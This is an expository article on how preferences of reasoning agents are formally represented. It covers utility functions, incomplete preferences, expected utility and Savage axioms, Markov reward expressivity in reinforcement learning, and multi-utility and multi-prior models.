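# Representing the preferences of reasoning agents: fixed utility functions and their alternatives

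## Preferences, rankings and the questions asked of a representation

A preference is a subjective comparison in which an agent values one thing more than another. Decision theorists, economists and computer scientists build formal models of agents, whether people, firms or machines, and for every model they need a way to represent what the agent prefers. The standard way is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. The modeller fixes one function at the start and treats everything the agent does as an attempt to maximize the function's average value. This model fits less well when an agent cannot rank some of its options, or when its preferences change as it reasons or depend on its beliefs and plans. Theorists have developed several other representations for those cases.

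The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who can holiday in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff, and who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Representing these preferences means writing down something from which anyone can read them off. A list would work: Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, Cardiff over Amsterdam. Three numbers would also work, such as 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff. The numbers 0, 10 and 11 would work equally well, since so far only their order carries information.

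### The basic vocabulary

A preference relation records which options an agent ranks at least as high as which others. "The agent ranks X at least as high as Y" is usually written X ≽ Y. For any two options X and Y, we can ask whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X, which gives four possible combinations of answers.

| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y) |
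| No | Yes | Strictly prefers Y (Y ≻ X) |
| Yes | Yes | Is indifferent (X ~ Y) |
| No | No | Finds X and Y incomparable |

The traveller strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. A passenger who would be equally happy on either side of the plane is indifferent between a left-side seat and a right-side one.

Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so the last row of the table stays empty. The traveller's preferences over the three cities are complete, but they would not be if we added a fourth city that the traveller could not rank against Bangkok. The requirement is plausible for a set of investment portfolios, but much less plausible when one option is that two more people in the world learn to read and the other is that two more people live to sixty.

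Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If the traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, she must also rank Cardiff above Amsterdam. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt even this requirement. A buyer choosing among three cars might compare one pair by speed, another by safety and the third by beauty, and so prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, the description of the option should include that fact.

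For a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the agent's ranking exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive, so even one incomparable pair rules out such a function.

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Lotteries can show how strong a preference is, which a ranking of the cities alone cannot do. If the traveller is indifferent between that ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

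Independence requires an agent that ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y (X ≽ Y) to keep that ranking when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Suppose a traveller ranks Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, and a coin toss will decide the holiday, with tails meaning Cardiff either way. The traveller must then rank "Bangkok on heads" at least as high as "Amsterdam on heads". Completeness, transitivity and independence are the main premises of the expected utility theorems, which state when an agent chooses as if it were maximising an average utility.

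### Telling indifference from incomparability

An agent who expresses no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may find them incomparable, and these attitudes look the same to an observer. The textbook case comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the war, a pupil asked Sartre for advice. The pupil wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940, by going to England to join the Free French Forces. But his mother lived alone with him and lived only for him. He was sure to help her if he stayed, whereas if he left he might be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. Neither Christian doctrine nor Kant's ethics settled the matter, and Sartre replied, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

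As Sartre tells it, the pupil is unsure about two things at once: what would come of his leaving, and how much a mother weighs against a national cause. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sets the first kind of doubt aside by giving the student good estimates of what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. The student still prefers neither option. Is he indifferent? The small improvement test gives a way to find out:

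1. Suppose that he is indifferent between joining and staying.
2. Improve one option slightly. He would now contribute a little more to the fight than before, and he prefers this improved version of joining to the original.
3. By transitivity, he must also prefer the improved version to staying.
4. But he does not. A slightly more useful post in the Free French leaves him as torn as he was.

So the supposition was false, and the options are incomparable. If the agent had been truly indifferent, any improvement to one option, however small, would have settled the choice, as adding a dollar to one of two identical banknotes would. Wang finds the same structure in a choice without tragic stakes, between a holiday in Barcelona, for Gaudí's architecture, and a cheaper one in Lisbon.

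The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a hint of the argument to Leonard Savage in 1954 and a worked version to Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later used it to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and Ruth Chang gave it its name. Some critics hold that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that the chooser does not know which. Others, including Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. They argue that "at least as good as" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and that in such a case it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

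Most of this dispute is about which option is better, so it has limited force against incomplete preferences. Even if there were a hidden fact about which career is better, a person could still lack a preference between the two, and a model of that person would have to record this. Parity doesn't change the record either, because options on a par get two noes in the table, as incomparable options do.

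A more awkward problem is that the test assumes indifference is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Suppose this drinker can taste only differences of ten grains or more. The drinker then has no preference between a cup with 22 grains and a cup with 16. Cutting the 22 grains to 10 is an improvement the drinker can taste, but the drinker still doesn't prefer the improved cup to the one with 16. This is the same pattern as the student's, but here it arises because the drinker can't taste small differences. The test therefore shows only that an agent either finds the options incomparable or has an indifference that is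 not transitive. Incomparability is the more plausible explanation for the student, because he fully understands the improvement and still has no preference.

Gaps in a ranking also differ in whether thought can close them. Sometimes an agent has not worked out a ranking that reflection would reveal, and only one way of filling the gap is correct. Sometimes the agent could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Other gaps may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long they think about it.

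### Attitudes and patterns of choice

Whether completeness is a demanding requirement or an empty one depends on what a preference is. A preference can be understood as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, a mental state that helps to explain the agent's behaviour, or as a pattern in the behaviour itself. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to psychology, an approach that became known as revealed preference theory.

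If preferences are patterns of choice, completeness is almost guaranteed, because an agent facing a choice has to do something, and whatever he does counts as what he prefers, even if he tossed a coin. But an agent may have no judgement about which option is better, so completeness is not guaranteed if preferences are judgements. Many philosophers add that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually holds and does not require anyone to form new ones. Richard Jeffrey's compromise is that a rational agent may have gaps in his preferences as long as he could fill them without breaking any other requirement, transitivity in particular. Most decision theorists accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory.

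Choices can also mislead an observer about attitudes. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that this person prefers A to B, but the person never opened the files and just likes whatever is on top of the pile. In a more extreme example, an individual knows what would make them happy but, through a fault in their "operating system", consistently picks the option that makes them least happy. Those choices are orderly, so a utility function can represent them exactly, but it ranks the options in the reverse of the order that describes what the individual wants.

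Incompleteness can be detected in behaviour, but only with more evidence than one choice per pair of options. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count an agent as preferring one option only if the attraction holds steady over time and under irrelevant changes of presentation. On that definition completeness is an empirical claim, and they argue that it is false of people. One of the experiments they cite, by Amos Tversky and colleagues, concerned two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between the two, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12%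 of cases. Random noise around a fixed ranking could explain occasional reversals, but a gap this large, in a direction the experimenters had predicted, is harder to explain that way. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer proposed that an agent that pays a small price to put off a decision has probably not ranked the options.

The two readings differ most when applied to machines. Those who take preferences to be mental states have usually denied that machines have any, while allowing that a machine's choices may fit a preference relation. Functionalists take a middle position. They hold that a preference is whatever plays the right causal role in producing behaviour, in a human, an animal or a machine, and that an agent has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour requires them. On this view, a machine could have incomplete preferences, because its inner workings might contain no ranking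 of two options even though it always outputs one of them.

### Preferences that rest on beliefs

People usually prefer toothpaste with fluoride because they believe that fluoride prevents cavities. Someone who stopped believing this might well stop preferring that toothpaste, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out. An agent with an intrinsic preference prefers an option for its own sake, not because of beliefs about what it leads to. A preference for healthy teeth may be intrinsic, or it may depend on beliefs about pain and dentists' bills.

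The distinction matters whenever an agent changes its behaviour. A shopper who switches brands after reading a study has revised a belief, so a model can explain the switch while keeping the shopper's intrinsic preferences fixed. A child who outgrows a favourite game seems to have changed intrinsic preferences.

Gaps in a ranking have the same two sources. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) separates imprecise tastes, where the agent has no settled way to weigh the outcomes, from imprecise beliefs, where it has no settled probabilities for them. Sartre's pupil had both problems, and better information about the route through Spain could have resolved only his imprecise beliefs.

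### Five questions for comparing representations

*Which preferences can it express?* A representation that gives each option a single number cannot mark two options as incomparable, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It must therefore misdescribe the student as indifferent or as having a preference.

An agent also has to act, so it matters whether the representation settles what to choose. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options always ranks at least one option at least as high as all the others. The student has no such option. A weaker rule permits any option as long as the agent prefers no other option to it. This rule lets the student either go or stay, and it is debatable whether that counts as an answer.

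One question about a representation is whether it keeps the agent from following dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another whose outcome it prefers. Agents with circular preferences are open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it could have kept. It is much less obvious that agents with gaps in their preferences run the same risk.

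Another question is whether a limited agent can compute the representation. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, while a utility function needs only a thousand numbers, and Cailloux and Destercke give mathematical and computational simplicity as a reason to keep completeness. Driverless cars show why this simplicity is attractive. The planner has to pick a trajectory at every time step, and in standard practice it scores each candidate by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and Wang observes that nobody claims they express a defensible ethical judgement. Incompleteness can also save work. Someone who has to pick one of five objects, and knows that one of them beats the other four, needs only those four comparisons out of a possible ten.

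*Does it predict what real agents do?* A representation can predict choices poorly and still serve well as a standard for how an agent ought to choose. For example, a recruiter who discovers an unconscious bias in past hiring decisions wants a model that departs from those decisions. Prediction is difficult because people seem to break several requirements at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experiment on choice under uncertainty, found departures from completeness and transitivity together. Most existing theories drop only one of these requirements. Models that drop both are coherent, but nobody had yet put one into the form shared by the standard theories of risk and uncertainty, or tested one against data.

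## One fixed ranking: the expected utility model

In the expected utility model, an agent has one ranking of final outcomes, and one utility function represents it. The agent values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit this model.

### The four axioms

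Their theorem applies to an agent with preferences over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The expression pX + (1−p)Z denotes a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The first three axioms are completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence requires that, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. The fourth axiom, continuity, requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1−p)Z.

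An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Here EU(X) = Σ pₖu(oₖ), where X yields outcome oₖ with probability pₖ.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Some people reject it because they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing a street carries a tiny chance of death.

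Independence is harder to defend against the counterexample that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version below, an organiser draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. No utility function satisfies both inequalities. A common explanation is that choosing L1 means risking a certain $2,400, whereas both L3 and L4 may pay nothing. Anyone who finds these preferences reasonable must either give up independence or count "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a different outcome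 from plain "nothing".

### Building a utility function

The theorem's proof also gives a way to measure utility. For example, the traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least might add Dublin to her list.

1. Give the best outcome, Cardiff, a utility of 1 and the worst, Amsterdam, a utility of 0.
2. For every other city, find the ticket between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as the city itself. By continuity there is one. For Bangkok it is the ticket with a 0.75 chance of Cardiff. Suppose that for Dublin it is the ticket with a 0.4 chance.
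3. Use those chances as the utilities: 0.75 for Bangkok and 0.4 for Dublin.
4. To evaluate any other lottery, replace each city in it with its matching ticket. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a ticket with a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff. That is less than 0.4, so she prefers a guaranteed trip to Dublin.

Independence allows the replacement in step 4, because swapping one prize for another she likes equally cannot change how she ranks the whole lottery. Once Cardiff and Amsterdam are the only prizes in every lottery, she only has to compare the chances of Cardiff. A lottery's chance of Cardiff after the replacement is its expected utility, so the averaging follows from the axioms, not from an extra assumption about how she treats risk.

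The 0 and 1 in step 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4 and Dublin 2.6, and the coin toss is worth 2.5, still less than Dublin. Each new number is 4u + 1, where u is the original utility. Any rescaling of the form au + b with a positive a represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Other transformations do not preserve them. For example, squaring the original utilities keeps the four cities in order but puts the coin toss at 0.28 and Dublin at 0.16, which reverses her preference between the two.

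Only comparisons between differences in utility are therefore meaningful. For this traveller, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but the number 0.75 has no meaning on its own. We also cannot compare utilities across people without further assumptions. Two travellers might have identical preferences over every lottery even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

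### Deriving probabilities from preferences

The traveller's tickets came with stated probabilities, but most decisions do not. A mountaineer who is considering a summit attempt has to judge the weather herself, and even with good regional statistics she must decide how far they apply to that day. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) covers such cases. Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which are what she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state:

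| Act | It stays dry | It rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | Dry walk with free hands | Soaking walk |
| Take the umbrella | Dry walk carrying an umbrella | Dry walk carrying an umbrella |

Savage proposed inferring an agent's beliefs from her bets. Suppose that, for the same prize, she would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads twice in a row, but would rather bet on a single toss landing heads than on rain. Her probability of rain then lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and bets on longer sequences of tosses narrow the range further.

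If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's six axioms, she ranks every act f by its expected utility, U(f) = Σ u(f(s))P(s), summed over the states s. The probability function P is unique, and the utility function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The axioms include completeness, transitivity and a counterpart of independence called the Sure Thing Principle, which, like independence, conflicts with the choices in Allais's example.

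Savage also needed an outcome to be equally desirable in every state. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not, since lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be specified as "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But Savage required preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather in a state where the weather is cold. It is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about impossible acts. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such acts by assigning both probability and desirability to propositions.

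Both theorems establish what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, but neither gives any reason to expect that a particular person or machine will satisfy them. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* offers readers a choice between accepting the axioms with their consequences and deciding which axiom to give up. Some philosophers argue that an agent who breaks an axiom will do worse by its own standards, but that is a separate argument with its own premises. The theorems also describe an agent's preferences rather than the mechanism behind them, so an agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating an expected utility or storing a utility anywhere.

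### What new evidence changes

Suppose our walker gives the dry walk with free hands a utility of 1, the dry walk carrying an umbrella 0.8 and the soaking walk 0. If she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.9 and taking it has 0.8, so she leaves it. If a forecast then raises her estimate to 30%, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 0.7, so she takes it. The forecast has reversed her preference between the two acts without changing her ranking of the three walks.

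The standard model builds in this division. In *Bounded Rationality*, a course text by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, an agent's degrees of belief change as she receives sensory information, while a separate intrinsic utility function assigns values to combinations of the things she ultimately cares about. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the ability to adapt behaviour to new information as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps.

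The model can therefore explain many changes of mind without changing the agent's values. But nothing in the model changes the utility function itself. When a child outgrows a game without learning anything new about it, the modeller has to either write down a new function or assume that the child's beliefs changed unnoticed.

### The triviality objection

Critics often complain that the model excludes no behaviour. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to complete histories in which the agent always acts as it in fact does, and 0 to all others. The agent maximises this function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows the researcher Rohin Shah in concluding that coherence, meaning conformity to the axioms, does not by itself make behaviour goal-directed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*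 (2024) also notes that expected utility maximisation trivially fits any behaviour when utility is defined over whole trajectories.

Even an agent caught in a money pump can pass the test. Suppose a traveller pays $1 to swap Cardiff for Bangkok, $1 to swap Bangkok for Amsterdam, and $1 to swap Amsterdam for Cardiff. If the history with exactly these trades has the highest utility, she has made no mistake.

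The objection is correct about unrestricted functions over histories, but modellers rarely use those. If utility depends only on the city she visits and the money she has left, and always rises with money, then no function fits her trades, because it would have to rank Cardiff with $3 less at least as high as Cardiff without that loss. The restricted model has content because it rules out some behaviour, but it also rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, a person may care about having kept a promise along the way, and a function of end states cannot represent that.

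Philosophers disagree about how finely a modeller may divide outcomes. John Broome and Johan Gustafsson treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Schwarz objects that someone might irrationally prefer one outcome and even pay to get it. Under Broome and Gustafsson's rule, that person violates the norm of maximising expected utility simply because her utility function cannot give the two outcomes different values.

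Limiting the complexity of the utility function also gives the model content. Twenty yes-or-no choices can produce 1,048,576 different histories, and an arbitrary utility function needs a separate number for each. A function that only counts how often the agent says yes can be written in one line. If a short function fits the choices seen so far, it also predicts the ones to come, whereas the trivial function predicts nothing because we can write it down only once we know the behaviour.

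*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how goal-directed a system is towards a candidate utility function. It models agents at every level of competence at maximising that function, and measures how well these models predict the system's behaviour. In one example, the function gives a mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can score as high as one that reliably finds it, since neither result looks like an accident. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that behavioural definitions of this kind can be too permissive, because an agent might count as pursuing anything outside its influence. Even a stone could then count as pursuing cheese. A proposition in the 2024 paper may exclude the stone, because it rules out goal-directedness towards any utility function whose value the system cannot affect.

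### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent accumulates utility over time. It repeatedly observes the state of its environment, acts and receives a number called a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 add up to 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916 = 4.016.

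In most systems the reward function is Markov, meaning each reward depends only on the agent's latest experience. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes a task, in some environment, that no Markov reward function can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

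Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. An agent walks through two rooms and must press the red button in one and the blue button in the other, in either order. Pressing red or blue earns r₁ or b₁ in the first room, and the discounted rewards r₂ or b₂ in the second. The acceptable policies earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, and the unacceptable ones earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. The two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

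Such failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the number of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A designer still has to know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

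### The axiom behind a reward signal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which preferences over histories a Markov reward can express. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to define a reward for each step, equal to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, which an agent with limited memory could not store.

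A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Placing t in front of both multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and this factor must be the same for all continuations. Preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

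u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, with expected utility ranking the lotteries over histories. The authors also formalised the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a closely related result from the assumption that preferences have no memory, and showed that plain undiscounted sums need a stronger one.

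The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. The agent prefers blue in the second room if it pressed red in the first, and red if it pressed blue. The first step therefore reverses a preference, but the axiom allows it only to weaken one. Recording the first button pressed as part of the state fixes this, because a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour is then enough.

Some goals violate the original axioms instead. Suppose an operator wants a taxi to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety margin at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0, and plan B earns 3 with a margin of −1, so the operator prefers A. Plan C earns 0 with a margin of +1. An equal mixture of A and C has an expected earning of 0.5, and an equal mixture of B and C has 1.5. Both mixtures meet the safety constraint, so the operator now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues show that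 constrained goals can violate independence in this way and can also violate continuity.

Later work examines these limits in more detail. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective and finds no single best one, because several can each express a task that the others cannot. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines multi-objective goals, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic rewards, where a second score matters only when the first is tied.

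Extra memory fixes many of the failures. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies what an agent can optimise by working backwards from the last step. With a finite horizon and no discounting, this method can optimise a utility of total reward only if the utility is linear or exponential. Adding a running total of past rewards to the state lets it handle a much wider class of utility functions. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the full history and looks for the least extra information the state must carry for step-by-step evaluation to work.

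However, memory does not help when an agent cannot rank its options. The 2026 framework still assumes complete preferences at every step, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a reward function already rules out incomparability. No reward function would describe Sartre's pupil, even if he remembered every conversation with his mother.

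## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions and probabilities

All the axioms of expected utility misdescribe real people to some degree. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann argued that completeness is also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He questioned whether rationality requires a definite comparison between every two lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had raised the same doubt in 1944 and mentioned a way to represent incomplete preferences, but they did not work out the details.

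Aumann gave conditions under which a single utility function assigns X a higher expected utility than Y whenever an agent with incomplete preferences prefers X to Y. One of the original theorems was false, and Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, repaired it by strengthening the continuity assumption or, alternatively, by requiring that a finite number of linear functions define the preference. Such a utility function still loses information, because it also ranks the pairs that the agent does not rank.

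### Ranking by unanimity

A multi-utility representation avoids this by using a set of utility functions and ranking one option above another only when every function in the set does. Suppose Sartre's student cannot settle how much the war should count against his mother's needs, but can narrow it down to two utility functions, u₁, which gives more weight to the war, and u₂, which gives more to his mother. His third option is to work for the Resistance near home.

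| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: join the Free French | 10 | 3 |
| A+: join, in a slightly more useful post | 11 | 4 |
| B: stay with his mother | 5 | 8 |
| C: work for the Resistance near home | 6 | 6 |

Both functions put A+ above A, so the student prefers A+ to A. They disagree about A and B, since one assigns 10 to A and 5 to B, while the other assigns 3 to A and 8 to B. They also disagree about A+ and B, since the first assigns 11 to A+ and the second assigns it only 4. A and B are therefore incomparable for him, and improving A to A+ doesn't change that, which is the pattern the small improvement test is meant to detect. C is incomparable with each of the other three.

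A lottery also has a pair of values, its expected utilities under u₁ and u₂. For example, a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B is worth 6.5 under both functions. The student therefore prefers this lottery to C, although he prefers neither A nor B to C.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out which preferences have this form. Their theorem, as Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, presents it, keeps transitivity and independence, replaces completeness with the trivial requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and restates continuity. The new continuity axiom requires rankings to survive in the limit: if Xₙ ≽ Yₙ at every step of two sequences of lotteries that approach X and Y, then X ≽ Y. Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

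X ≽ Y exactly when Σ pₖu(oₖ) ≥ Σ qₖu(oₖ) for every u in U,

where X yields outcome oₖ with probability pₖ and Y yields it with probability qₖ.

Independence implies that a preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them, that is, how much probability moves from which outcomes to which others. The shifts of probability that the agent regards as at least as good as no change form a convex cone, because the axioms imply that adding two such shifts, or scaling one up or down, gives another. Any closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space contains the shifts that do not lower the expected value of one particular utility function. A set of utility functions therefore represents the preference. If the preference is complete, the cone is a single half-space and one function is enough.

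Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the theorem for lotteries over a compact set of outcomes, such as all sums of money from $0 to $100. They left open whether it also holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from any set. Leonetti showed that it does if the set of outcomes is finite or countable. For every uncountable set, some preference satisfies the axioms but has no such representation.

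### Uniqueness and measurement

A single expected utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. In a set, each function has its own zero and unit, so the two sixes in C's row do not mean that C is equally good from both points of view. Sets with different members can also represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of u₁ and u₂, which gives A and B 6.5 each and C 6, leaves the student's preferences unchanged, because the average agrees with u₁ and u₂ whenever they agree with each other. Leonetti proves that two sets represent the same preferences only if they become identical after we add all positive multiples, constants, weighted averages and limits of their members.

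The student's preferences do not determine how many utility functions are in the set or which ones. A statement such as "three quarters of his utility functions favour joining" has no meaning in this model, since we could change the proportion by adding functions without changing the preferences that the set represents.

A function in the set may also give two options equal utility when the agent strictly prefers one of them. The student strictly prefers an even chance of A+ or B to C. This lottery is worth 8 under u₁ and 6 under u₂, but u₂ also gives C a utility of 6. In *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, Evren (2014) notes that the 2004 theorem typically produces some such functions, and identifies the preferences that a compact set of functions can represent without them.

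Incomplete preferences are also harder to measure. The earlier method assigned a utility to each city by finding a ticket that the traveller liked exactly as much. We can try it on the student by adding internment in a Spanish camp, worth 0 according to both functions, and offering him tickets that give A+ with probability p and the camp otherwise. A ticket is worth 11p according to u₁ and 4p according to u₂, so it matches A at p = 10/11 under u₁ but at p = 3/4 under u₂. He prefers A when p is below 0.75 and the ticket when p is above about 0.91, and in between he cannot rank them. No ticket matches A, which is why the theorem could not use von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of continuity. An interviewer gets an interval instead of a number, and has to distinguish "I can't say" from "I don't mind" at every question.

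An interviewer who stops early also ends up with a set of possible rankings, even if the person's own ranking is complete. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that call one option "necessarily preferred" when every ranking consistent with the answers so far puts it first. Suppose someone scores options on three criteria and prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If criteria on which two options tie never affect the comparison, this person must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The interviewer still cannot tell how they compare (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). More questions would fill that gap, but the student's gap would remain however long the interview lasted. The same mathematics represents both cases, so a set of utility functions does not by itself show that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

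### One utility function, many probabilities

Gaps can also come from beliefs. Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 1961 holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose an agent is sure only that there is at least one ball of each colour. Each of these bets pays $100:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30/90 |
| II | Black | From 1/90 to 59/90 |
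| III | Red or yellow | From 31/90 to 89/90 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60/90 |

People typically choose I over II and IV over III. No single probability function explains both choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model with one utility function and a set of probability functions. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, took its name from Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainties without them. In this model f ≻ g exactly when

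Σ u(f(s))P(s) > Σ u(g(s))P(s) for every P in the set,

with sums over the states s. Bewley's axioms keep completeness for lotteries with known probabilities, so every gap comes from beliefs. The preference is complete if and only if the set contains a single probability function.

Bewley's agent cannot rank I against II, or III against IV. Raising the prize on red to $101 does not change this, because black might still be much more likely than red. So an agent who cares only about money can face a deadlock similar to the student's.

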